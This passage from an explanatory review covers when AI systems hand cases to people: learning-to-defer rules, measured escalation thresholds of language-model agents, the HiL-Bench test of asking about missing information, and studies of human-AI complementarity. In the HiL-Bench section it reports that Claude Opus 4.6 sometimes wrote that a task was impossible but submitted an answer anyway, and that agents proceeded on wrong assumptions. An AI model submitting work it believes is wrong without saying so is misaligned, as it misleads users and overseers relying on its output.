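With the fixed threshold, the machine hands over the unpigmented cases, which it should keep, and keeps the pigmented ones, which the doctor would judge better.

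"Learning to defer" replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison between the machine and the expert on each case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that if only errors count and reviews are free, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right about it. With a charge for the expert's time, in the notation used here, the machine hands over case x when p(x) < 1 − q(x) − c(x)/w. Madras and colleagues show that learning to defer reduces to the older approach, with its fixed penalty for declining, when the expert does equally well on every case.

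To apply this rule, a developer has to estimate how well the reviewer will do on a case before the reviewer sees it. Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as an extra answer the model can give, and during training that answer counts as correct whenever the expert was correct. The method requires a record of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers. In breast screening, such a record would contain few cancers to learn from, and it would go out of date when the staff changed.

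The method also lets the model specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger one and the model is too simple to handle both. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to everyone and does badly on both groups. Training it together with the handover rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. Leitão and colleagues worried about this specialization because such a model can't take over the expert's cases when the expert is away.

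Much of the early evidence used simulated people. Madras and colleagues simulated three kinds of decision-maker, including one biased against a group, and found that the learned rule could make the whole system more accurate and less biased. Mozannar and Sontag used some real human labels for everyday images, but their chest X-ray experiment used simulated experts. These experiments test whether an algorithm can exploit a stable pattern of human strengths and weaknesses, but not how stable real reviewers' patterns are.

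### Do language models follow the rule?

A programmer can write an explicit threshold into a classifier, but a language model working as an agent usually has none, and whether it acts or asks depends on its training and instructions. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured the thresholds implied by the behavior of eight such models.

The four main datasets record real decisions or judgments: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. The case usually came with a hint about how reliable the prediction would be, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. In the second, the model saw its prediction and either implemented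 it or escalated the case to a person.

All the models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a line to each model's choices and took the accuracy at which it escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. The last column below shows how much a mistake would have to cost, relative to a review, to justify that threshold under the cost formula.

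| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no value fits |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even when the hint indicates certainty. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had no information about costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would change its handover policy by a factor of five without anyone deciding to.

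DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints. To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, they compared how often it escalated without a hint with how often it had escalated at each stated accuracy. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the inferred estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy. Averages could hide larger errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% on average, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

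Overconfidence lowers the effective threshold by the amount the model overestimates its accuracy. If a model overestimates its accuracy by 10 points and is set to hand over cases below 75%, it hands over only those where its actual accuracy is below 65%. A well-calibrated model behaves the same way if it correctly lowers its threshold from 75% to 65% to allow for a reviewer's 10% error rate. An evaluator who sees only which cases are handed over can't distinguish the two models, and needs to measure the model's calibration and the reviewer's accuracy separately.

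The researchers also tried to get two of the models to use a chosen threshold. They counted a choice as correct if it matched a cost ratio of 4, which implies a threshold of 75%.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told that a mistake costs four times as much as escalating | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Told the cost, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

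Part of this gain comes from telling the model the cost ratio, without which it can't target 75%. For Qwen, however, this information barely helped until the model also reasoned at length.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked even better. The training examples worked through the arithmetic by taking the accuracy from the hint, calculating the error rate, multiplying it by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. Qwen3.5-9B then chose correctly about 100% of the time, including on the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of its training.

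Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates its ability, because the test included cost ratios as high as 50, where the threshold is 98% and any figure in that range leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, where the accuracy estimate matters more, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught the model to apply the cost rule, but an agent at work is seldom told reliably how accurate it is on the case in front of it.

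The test also leaves out much of what makes handing over difficult. It treats the recorded human decision as the right answer, so a person who receives a case is always scored as correct. Each escalation has the same cost however many came before it, so the test doesn't account for a growing queue. The costs are also known and fixed, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list as a limitation. They tested only yes-or-no predictions.

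The eight models are well behind today's best, and newer models do better in some respects. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents on general-assistant and airline customer-service tasks, finds that calibration has improved noticeably in recent frontier models, but their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has improved on only some benchmarks. A cost threshold needs both calibration and this ability. A model that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold makes it hand over either everything or nothing.

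### Asking about missing information

An agent can also go wrong because its instructions leave something out. If a user asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without saying what counts as quick, the agent can't work out the answer, however skilled it is. HiL-Bench, a test by the company Scale AI, measures whether agents notice such gaps and ask about them. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test was built.

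One study planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve. Half the tasks were software repairs and half were database queries. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. Human auditors checked that each gap was realistic and that an agent couldn't guess or look up the answer. Most gaps become apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions about the database tasks without opening the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

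A second language model plays the human. It compares each question with a list of the planted gaps and returns the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The model had 97% precision and 91% sensitivity when checked against human labels.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap. Sensitivity, which the paper calls blocker recall, is the share of gaps the agent asked about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

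Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its sensitivity is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, so using the harmonic mean stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything.

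The first results, from spring 2026, were poor. A task counts as solved if at least one of three tries succeeds. This is more lenient than real use, where an agent usually gets one try.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Sensitivity | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
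| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

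The GPT models usually missed gaps and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway, so noticing a problem and acting on it are separate skills.

### What Ask-F1 hides

The software rows also show a weakness in Ask-F1. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 because it asked fewer needless questions, yet it asked about fewer of the gaps and solved 1.3% of the tasks, compared with 9.4% for Claude.

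Precision and sensitivity are interchangeable in the Ask-F1 formula. For example, a task might have four gaps, including which of two databases the agent should erase. An agent that asks eight questions and covers all four gaps has a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 100%. One that asks two questions and covers two gaps has a precision of 100% and a sensitivity of 50%. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, even though the first only wasted its user's time with four needless questions, while the second may erase the wrong database.

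The cost rule gives the two agents different totals unless the penalty for a missed gap is exactly three times the penalty for a question. If each question carries a penalty of c and each missed gap a penalty of w, the first agent's total is 8c and the second's is 2c + 2w. If w is 100 times c, the second agent's total is 202c, about 25 times the first's. An evaluation of agents that can do damage should therefore report needless questions and missed gaps separately, and weight the missed gaps by the harm they could do. HiL-Bench reports both parts of the score, but it counts every gap equally.

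Any training reward for asking questions sets a threshold for when to ask, whether or not its designers think of it that way. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't. Ignoring a further bonus for the share of gaps found, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap. The training improved both precision and sensitivity, and a model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking in software tasks.

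### Newer agents and the software around them

Scores have risen quickly since the spring. In early December 2026, the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and Grok 4.7 at 76%, with margins of error of four to five points. GPT-6 Astra scored 65%, Gemini 4 Argon 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 59%. These figures appear to be shares of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38%, so the best agents have about doubled its result in less than a year.

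The ranking gives only one number for each agent and doesn't show how many questions the newer agents ask to achieve it. Also, two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data.

Whether an agent asks for help depends on its tools and instructions as well as the model. In May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (*HiL-Dynamics*) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. After they added a separate tool for asking questions and firm instructions to use it, Codex solved 53% but Claude Code only 15%. A rule against inferring answers from the existing code helped Claude Code most but made little difference to Codex. A model's score in one tool is therefore a poor guide to its score in another.

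HiL-Bench also makes asking look more useful than it would be in ordinary work, because every task contains several gaps. An agent that asks four useful and four needless questions per task has a precision of 50%. If only one task in ten had gaps, and the agent still asked four needless questions on every task, only four of its 44 questions over ten tasks would be useful, a precision of 9%. The simulated human also answers at once, never gives a wrong answer to a question it accepts, and never gets approval fatigue.

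Similar tests are appearing outside software. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test, released in November, of 19 models on 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. The test is partly meant to check whether models recognize that a fact is missing before they reach a conclusion.

### Handing over partway through

Most handover rules act either before the machine starts on a case or after it has finished. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a model that can stop in the middle of its reasoning and pass the case to a larger model. The same mathematics would apply if the case went to a person.

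As the small model writes, a separate program tracks signs of uncertainty, such as how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over possible next words. It uses these signs to keep a running estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. Once the answer is complete, the system applies the rule derived above to this estimate. In Shaikh's notation, q is the chance that the recipient is right, and the threshold is q minus the ratio of the cost of handing over to the cost of an error.

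Earlier in the reasoning, handing over also saves the compute that the remaining steps would use, but waiting for another step may show that the model is on the right track after all. In a simulation where each step used little compute, the benefit of waiting outweighed the savings from stopping. The best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the reasoning and jumped to 75% at the end. A simpler rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 62% of cases at the first step.

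Shaikh also ran a small test with real models, in which a weak coding model could hand any of 257 programming tasks to a stronger one. The test used a constant threshold for handing over instead of the optimal schedule. The weak model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone. When it handed over 37% of them, on average 29% of the way through, the pair solved 74.7%. The two models together generated about as much text as the weak one had alone, because stopping failing attempts early saved about as much text as the stronger model added. Letting the weak model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over required over 40% more text for the same accuracy.

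The stronger model solved 80.9% of all tasks, but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the weak model failed. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and the same may be true of people and machines. A system that sets its threshold by the recipient's average accuracy will therefore hand over too many cases.

Confident mistakes were the main weakness of the method. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases in the simulation give off the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The share of cases handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed more help.

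With human reviewers, the savings would probably be smaller. A person's time usually costs far more than the machine's remaining steps, so there is more reason to wait and see whether help is needed. Stopping early would still make sense if the next step can't be undone or if a person needs time to respond.

A system can also hand over only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference into ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. A language model rated every aspect, and a selection rule chose which ratings to take from human reviewers instead. With 20% to 30% of the human ratings, the system predicted final review scores about as well as with all of them. Reviewers' time would probably fall by less than the number of ratings, since a reviewer who rates only a paper's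 soundness still has to read most of it.

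## When people and machine together beat either alone

Even with a carefully chosen threshold, a system can do worse than its machine or its people would alone. *Complementarity* means that people and machine together do better than either would alone. If people would be right 85% of the time when deciding every case, and the machine 90%, the combined system shows complementarity only if it is right more than 90% of the time.

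Two weaker claims can be mistaken for complementarity. A developer may show that people do better with the machine than without it, which researchers call *augmentation*. In the example, a combined accuracy of 88% would count as augmentation, even though the machine alone would have done better. A developer may also show that a system saves labor at about the same accuracy. The Norwegian plan in which software clears exams with scores of 1 to 5 comes close to this, since it halves the reading but finds slightly fewer cancers. That tradeoff may be a good reason to adopt the plan, but it doesn't show complementarity.

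### Different errors, and a rule that can find them

Suppose a person and a machine judge the same 1,000 cases, and each gets 900 right. How much they could gain by working together depends on how many cases they both get wrong.

| | Same errors | Unrelated errors | Entirely different errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 810 | 800 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Only the machine right | 0 | 90 | 100 |
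| Both wrong | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Best possible team | 90% | 99% | 100% |

A team is most accurate when each case goes to whichever member, person or machine, will get it right. If both make the same errors, no handover rule can help. An evaluator can calculate this maximum accuracy before anyone designs a rule, using cases with known answers that both the person and the machine have judged.

Getting near the ceiling requires a rule that identifies which cases to hand over. In the last column, if the machine hands over 200 cases at random, the person corrects about 20 of the machine's errors but makes about 20 new ones, so accuracy stays at 90%. Suppose the machine instead hands over the 200 cases it is least confident about, and these include 80 of its 100 errors. The person corrects all 80. The machine would have been right about the other 120, and if the person's errors are spread evenly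 over the cases the machine gets right, the person gets about 13 of those 120 wrong. With the machine's 20 errors on the cases it kept, the team makes about 33 errors and is nearly 97% accurate.

Complementarity has two conditions. The team beats the machine alone only if people make fewer errors on the handed-over cases than the machine would have made, and it beats people alone only if the machine makes fewer errors on the kept cases than people would have made. Evaluators can't confirm the second condition from normal use, because people don't judge the kept cases.

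*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn each party's calibrated probability into a single answer. It proves that, without further knowledge of how the parties' judgments relate, the only rules guaranteed never to do worse than the weaker party are those that always follow the same party. A confidence threshold therefore lacks this guarantee, even when one party is very confident. It can still work well in practice, but only because of facts about the particular people and machine, which someone has to measure.

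People and machines often err on different cases. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because their errors differed systematically. But such groups pool several opinions on every case, which saves no labor. A handover system usually acts on one opinion per case, so it has to choose between the person's and the machine's.

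Choosing between a person and a machine is easier when their strengths differ predictably. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* covers the grading of liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. The combined system needed 74% to 92% fewer assessments from radiologists.

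### What happens when AI advises people

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report the pooled effects in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring can be compared.

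| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

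In the typical experiment, people working with AI did better than people alone but not better than the AI alone. Participants chose among fixed options in decision tasks and produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The estimate for creation tasks is based on only 34 effects, and the true effect could be zero.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same procedure for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI's advice.

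More than 95% of the systems in the review had this design, in which a person sees the AI's suggestion and then makes the final decision. It suits fields where a person must decide for legal, ethical or safety reasons. But the person has to judge both the case and whether to trust the AI, every time. A handover system uses a rule to make the second judgment. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps or hurts.

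The negative average is therefore poor evidence against handing cases to people. It applies more directly to systems where the machine proposes and a person approves, such as Claude Code's Manual mode, and to any reviewers who see the machine's answer along with the case they are handed.

In experiments that compare who hands over cases, people and machines do better together when the machine chooses which cases to pass on. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, gave people and an AI the same classification task, at which the AI was better. The pair outperformed the AI alone when the AI passed cases to people, but not when people passed cases to the AI. According to the working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, the AI benefited even from people who were bad at the task. People probably delegated badly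 because they couldn't tell which cases they would get wrong. Dislike of algorithms did not explain it, since they tried diligently to follow the delegation strategy they had received.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* reports a similar pattern for chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Physicians alone were 80.8% accurate and the AI alone 84.7%. Accuracy was 82.4% when physicians went first and passed their uncertain cases to the AI, and 86.9% when the AI went first and passed its uncertain cases to a physician. In the AI-first arrangement, the AI could decide up to 79% of cases. Its 2.2-point lead over the AI alone could be due to chance.

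### Newer syntheses

The 2024 review covers mostly older systems, and the average effect was already changing in its most recent studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

On average, however, people and generative AI together have not beaten the better of the two alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies, screen them and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (an average effect size of 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others didn't provide a usable measurement of the AI alone and so couldn't show whether the combination beat both.

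Experiments that divided the work between people and AI, for example by giving them different subtasks, came closer to complementarity than other experiments. This result is encouraging for handover systems, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons.

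Another explanation for the poor average is that participants had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical study, people worked through 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included feedback. When the AI explained its suggestions but people got no feedback, the combination scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, although the interval for that figure includes zero. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the difference could have another cause.

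If Berger and colleagues are right, whether people and machine together beat either alone depends partly on how soon reviewers find out that they were wrong. A coding agent's user may see a failed test within minutes. A radiologist may wait a year or two for an interval cancer to appear, and reviewers never learn about many of their errors.

### Designing the division of labor

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to decide which cases to automate and what to show people on the others. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The machine gives a calibrated probability, x, that the answer is yes. If the machine decides, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the probability that a person who has seen x decides correctly. The system should hand over a case when

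V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

V is what economists call a *sufficient statistic*. A designer who knows V, and how often the machine gives each value of x, can find the most accurate system without knowing why people respond as they do, because V already includes the combined effect of any overconfidence, distrust of the machine or reduced effort. A perfectly rational person would never be less accurate than the machine's estimate, because they could always copy it. Automating a case improves accuracy only because real people depart from the estimate when they shouldn't.

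To measure V, Agarwal and colleagues ran an online fact-checking experiment in July 2024. About 1,500 US adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, of which about 65% were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could look things up, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at $20. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When it was 81%, they were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by copying it. By this measure, the best system would give people the statements with estimates between 33% and 69%, show them the estimate, and automate the rest.

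*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a two-stage experiment whose design the researchers registered in advance. In September 2024 they tested five systems on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each system. The table also shows the AI's accuracy when it decides every statement alone. The times are averages over all statements, with zero for those the AI decides itself.

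| Who decides | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 |
| People, with one of three rough estimates | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate for each statement | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 |

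Showing people the estimate produced augmentation, raising their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced complementarity, beating the AI's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and cut people's time by more than half. Also showing people the estimate on the statements handed to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance, so nearly all of the benefit came from deciding who should judge each statement.

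A cleverer combination would have added little. A statistical model that used both the AI's estimates and people's own probability judgments reached 75.3%. People fell short mostly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false in the first stage, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised the accuracy of people who saw the AI's estimate by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of it would have added only 0.1.

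Radiologists may have the opposite problem. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in which radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information relative to their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The radiology experiment still led to much the same design, in which each case goes either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

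The method assumes that V stays the same when the system changes, which requires people who see a given estimate to be equally accurate whichever cases the machine keeps. In the second stage, all five predictions came within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. The largest error was for people working without the AI's estimates, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. This limits how much a handover can gain, since the cases the machine passes on tend to be hard for people too.

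### Handing over too much

When difficulty overlaps in this way, the number of errors can fall and then rise as the machine hands more cases to people. In the invented example below, a machine sorts 1,000 cases into five groups of 200 by its confidence. It would make 150 errors if it decided every case.

| Machine's confidence | Machine's errors | Doctors' errors | Total errors if doctors get this group and all less confident ones |
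|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80 | 50 | 120 |
| Low | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| Middle | 20 | 24 | 114 |
| High | 8 | 20 | 126 |
| Highest | 2 | 16 | 140 |

People and the machine both make more errors on cases where the machine is less confident, but the machine's errors increase faster. The best system hands people the two groups of cases where the machine is least confident. Handing over the middle group as well adds 200 reviews and four errors.

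Konuk, Welch and colleagues found this pattern with real doctors in their 2024 paper, *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. Sixty-six doctors, about 14 per exam, had the same task as the models, which was to classify ovarian tumors in ultrasound images as cancerous or not. The images came from 3,652 patients at 20 centers in eight countries, and tissue analysis provided the correct answers. The researchers plotted the errors of the model and the doctors together at each level of coverage. At their best settings, the joint systems outperformed both the doctors and the models, but they got worse when more cases than that were handed to the doctors.

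The ordinary risk-coverage curve measures errors only on the cases the model keeps, so it doesn't show this optimum and makes declining as many cases as possible look best. It can also lead evaluators to choose the wrong method. One way of adjusting a model's confidence looked unimpressive on the usual measures but gave the best results when the model worked with doctors.

The best coverage, or share of cases the model keeps, varied widely. On patients from the same centers and devices as the training data, one method did best when the model kept 60% of cases and another when it kept 95%. With unfamiliar hospitals or devices, the best systems needed more help from doctors, so a threshold chosen on familiar data may send doctors too few cases. Konuk and colleagues recommend collecting new data to adjust the threshold in each new setting. Their results probably overstate somewhat how well the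 joint systems perform, because they report each model with the confidence measure that gave the lowest joint error at any threshold, while a hospital has to choose the measure and the threshold in advance.

Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) was an early medical system built around complementarity between clinicians and AI. It uses an existing diagnostic program's confidence scores to learn when to accept the program's answer and when to leave the case to clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that in one scenario, using a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with double reading and arbitration, while missing the same share of cancers.

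On those figures, CoDoC produced fewer false alarms than the clinicians and reduced their work without missing more cancers. But Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical. As in the Norwegian calculations, the researchers reused existing readings instead of testing clinicians on the cases CoDoC passed to them.

### Testing the team or testing the machine

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should routinely test people and AI together. One reason they give is that benchmarks comparing AI alone with people alone encourage developers to replace workers. Their most relevant point for handover systems is that the two kinds of test measure different things. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that the model that is most accurate on its own can make a team less useful, because people find it harder to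 predict when a complex model will be wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of the machine alone, which are fast and cheap, for basic screening. Developers would then test designs with simulated people, and save trials with real people for systems close to release. HiL-Bench, which has a simulated user, belongs in the middle group. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated people probably show too little of real people's bias, fatigue and variety. For a first full test, they suggest giving real software problems to people alone, AI alone, and two kinds of human-AI team. Such a test could detect complementarity, unlike most of the experiments in *AutoAnalysis*.

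A practical objection is that team results go out of date quickly. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best division of labor for their fact-checking task after replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They used the value of V measured in 2024 and ran no new experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
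| Accuracy if people decide everything with its estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Share of statements handed over in the best system | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain of the best system over the AI alone, in points | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Having people judge every statement with the AI's estimate to help them was predicted to do slightly better than the AI alone when the AI was GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse with the newer model. The best system would still send people about one statement in seven, but most of these are close calls on which people are barely more accurate than the AI.

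The remaining gain of 0.4 points is also too small to trust. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that rate held for all its apparent errors, about 8% of the statements would have doubtful official answers, far more than the 0.4% that make up the gain.

Team results also depend on who the people are. In *AutoAnalysis*, workers recruited through online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people's skill at working with AI can distort a comparison, and think researchers should start by learning to measure that skill. A trial with expert radiologists is therefore weak evidence of how a clinic staffed by trainees would perform, even with the same software.

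Agarwal and colleagues measure people separately from the machine, so a result can be updated without repeating the whole experiment. But people may respond differently to a model they know is better, and V would then need to be measured again. The calculation also counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth keeping even alongside a more accurate and cheaper machine if they prevent rare but very damaging errors. A gain of 0.4 points would matter a great deal if the errors prevented were deleted databases or missed cancers.

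## How the cases people see change their judgement

Larsen and colleagues, in their Norwegian calculations, and Agarwal and colleagues, in their fact-checking model, both assume that people would judge a case the same way whichever other cases the machine kept. This assumption can fail because handed-over cases tend to be harder and contain a different share of positives, and because reviewers can learn something from the handover itself. If it fails, a reviewer's error on ordinary work is the wrong value for e_h, the error on handed-over cases in the formula for whole-system error.

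### Harder cases

Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take more wildlife photos than conservationists can check, and most of the photos contain no animal. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a model to filter out the empty photos and hand over the roughly 1% it was unsure about. Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time on ordinary photos. When 198 people recruited online judged photos that the model had handed over, they were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anyone who assumed the accuracy measured on ordinary photos would expect about 40 errors per 1,000 handed-over photos, instead of about 420.

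Part of that gap comes from the design, because the two groups of people were different and the researchers chose 80 handed-over photos on which the model was right exactly half the time. But people were also worse at the photos the model got wrong. Without seeing the model's answer, they were right on 66% of the photos it had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance.

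Experts can do badly on such cases too. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), experts judged statements about nondisclosure agreements that a model had misclassified. Their F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) was only 34%, far below what people had achieved on ordinary items. The model got 11.3% of the test items wrong. The researchers estimate that if a rule handed exactly those items to experts, the model and experts together would score 92.6%, compared with 100% if the experts were perfect. The estimate is rough because it treats an F1 score as accuracy.

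A real handover rule would also send experts some items that the model got right, and the experts would probably do better on those. The division of labor could still be worthwhile, since the experts would need about 14 hours instead of 123. But an evaluator who assumed the experts made no mistakes would miss nearly all of the system's remaining errors.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory search by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

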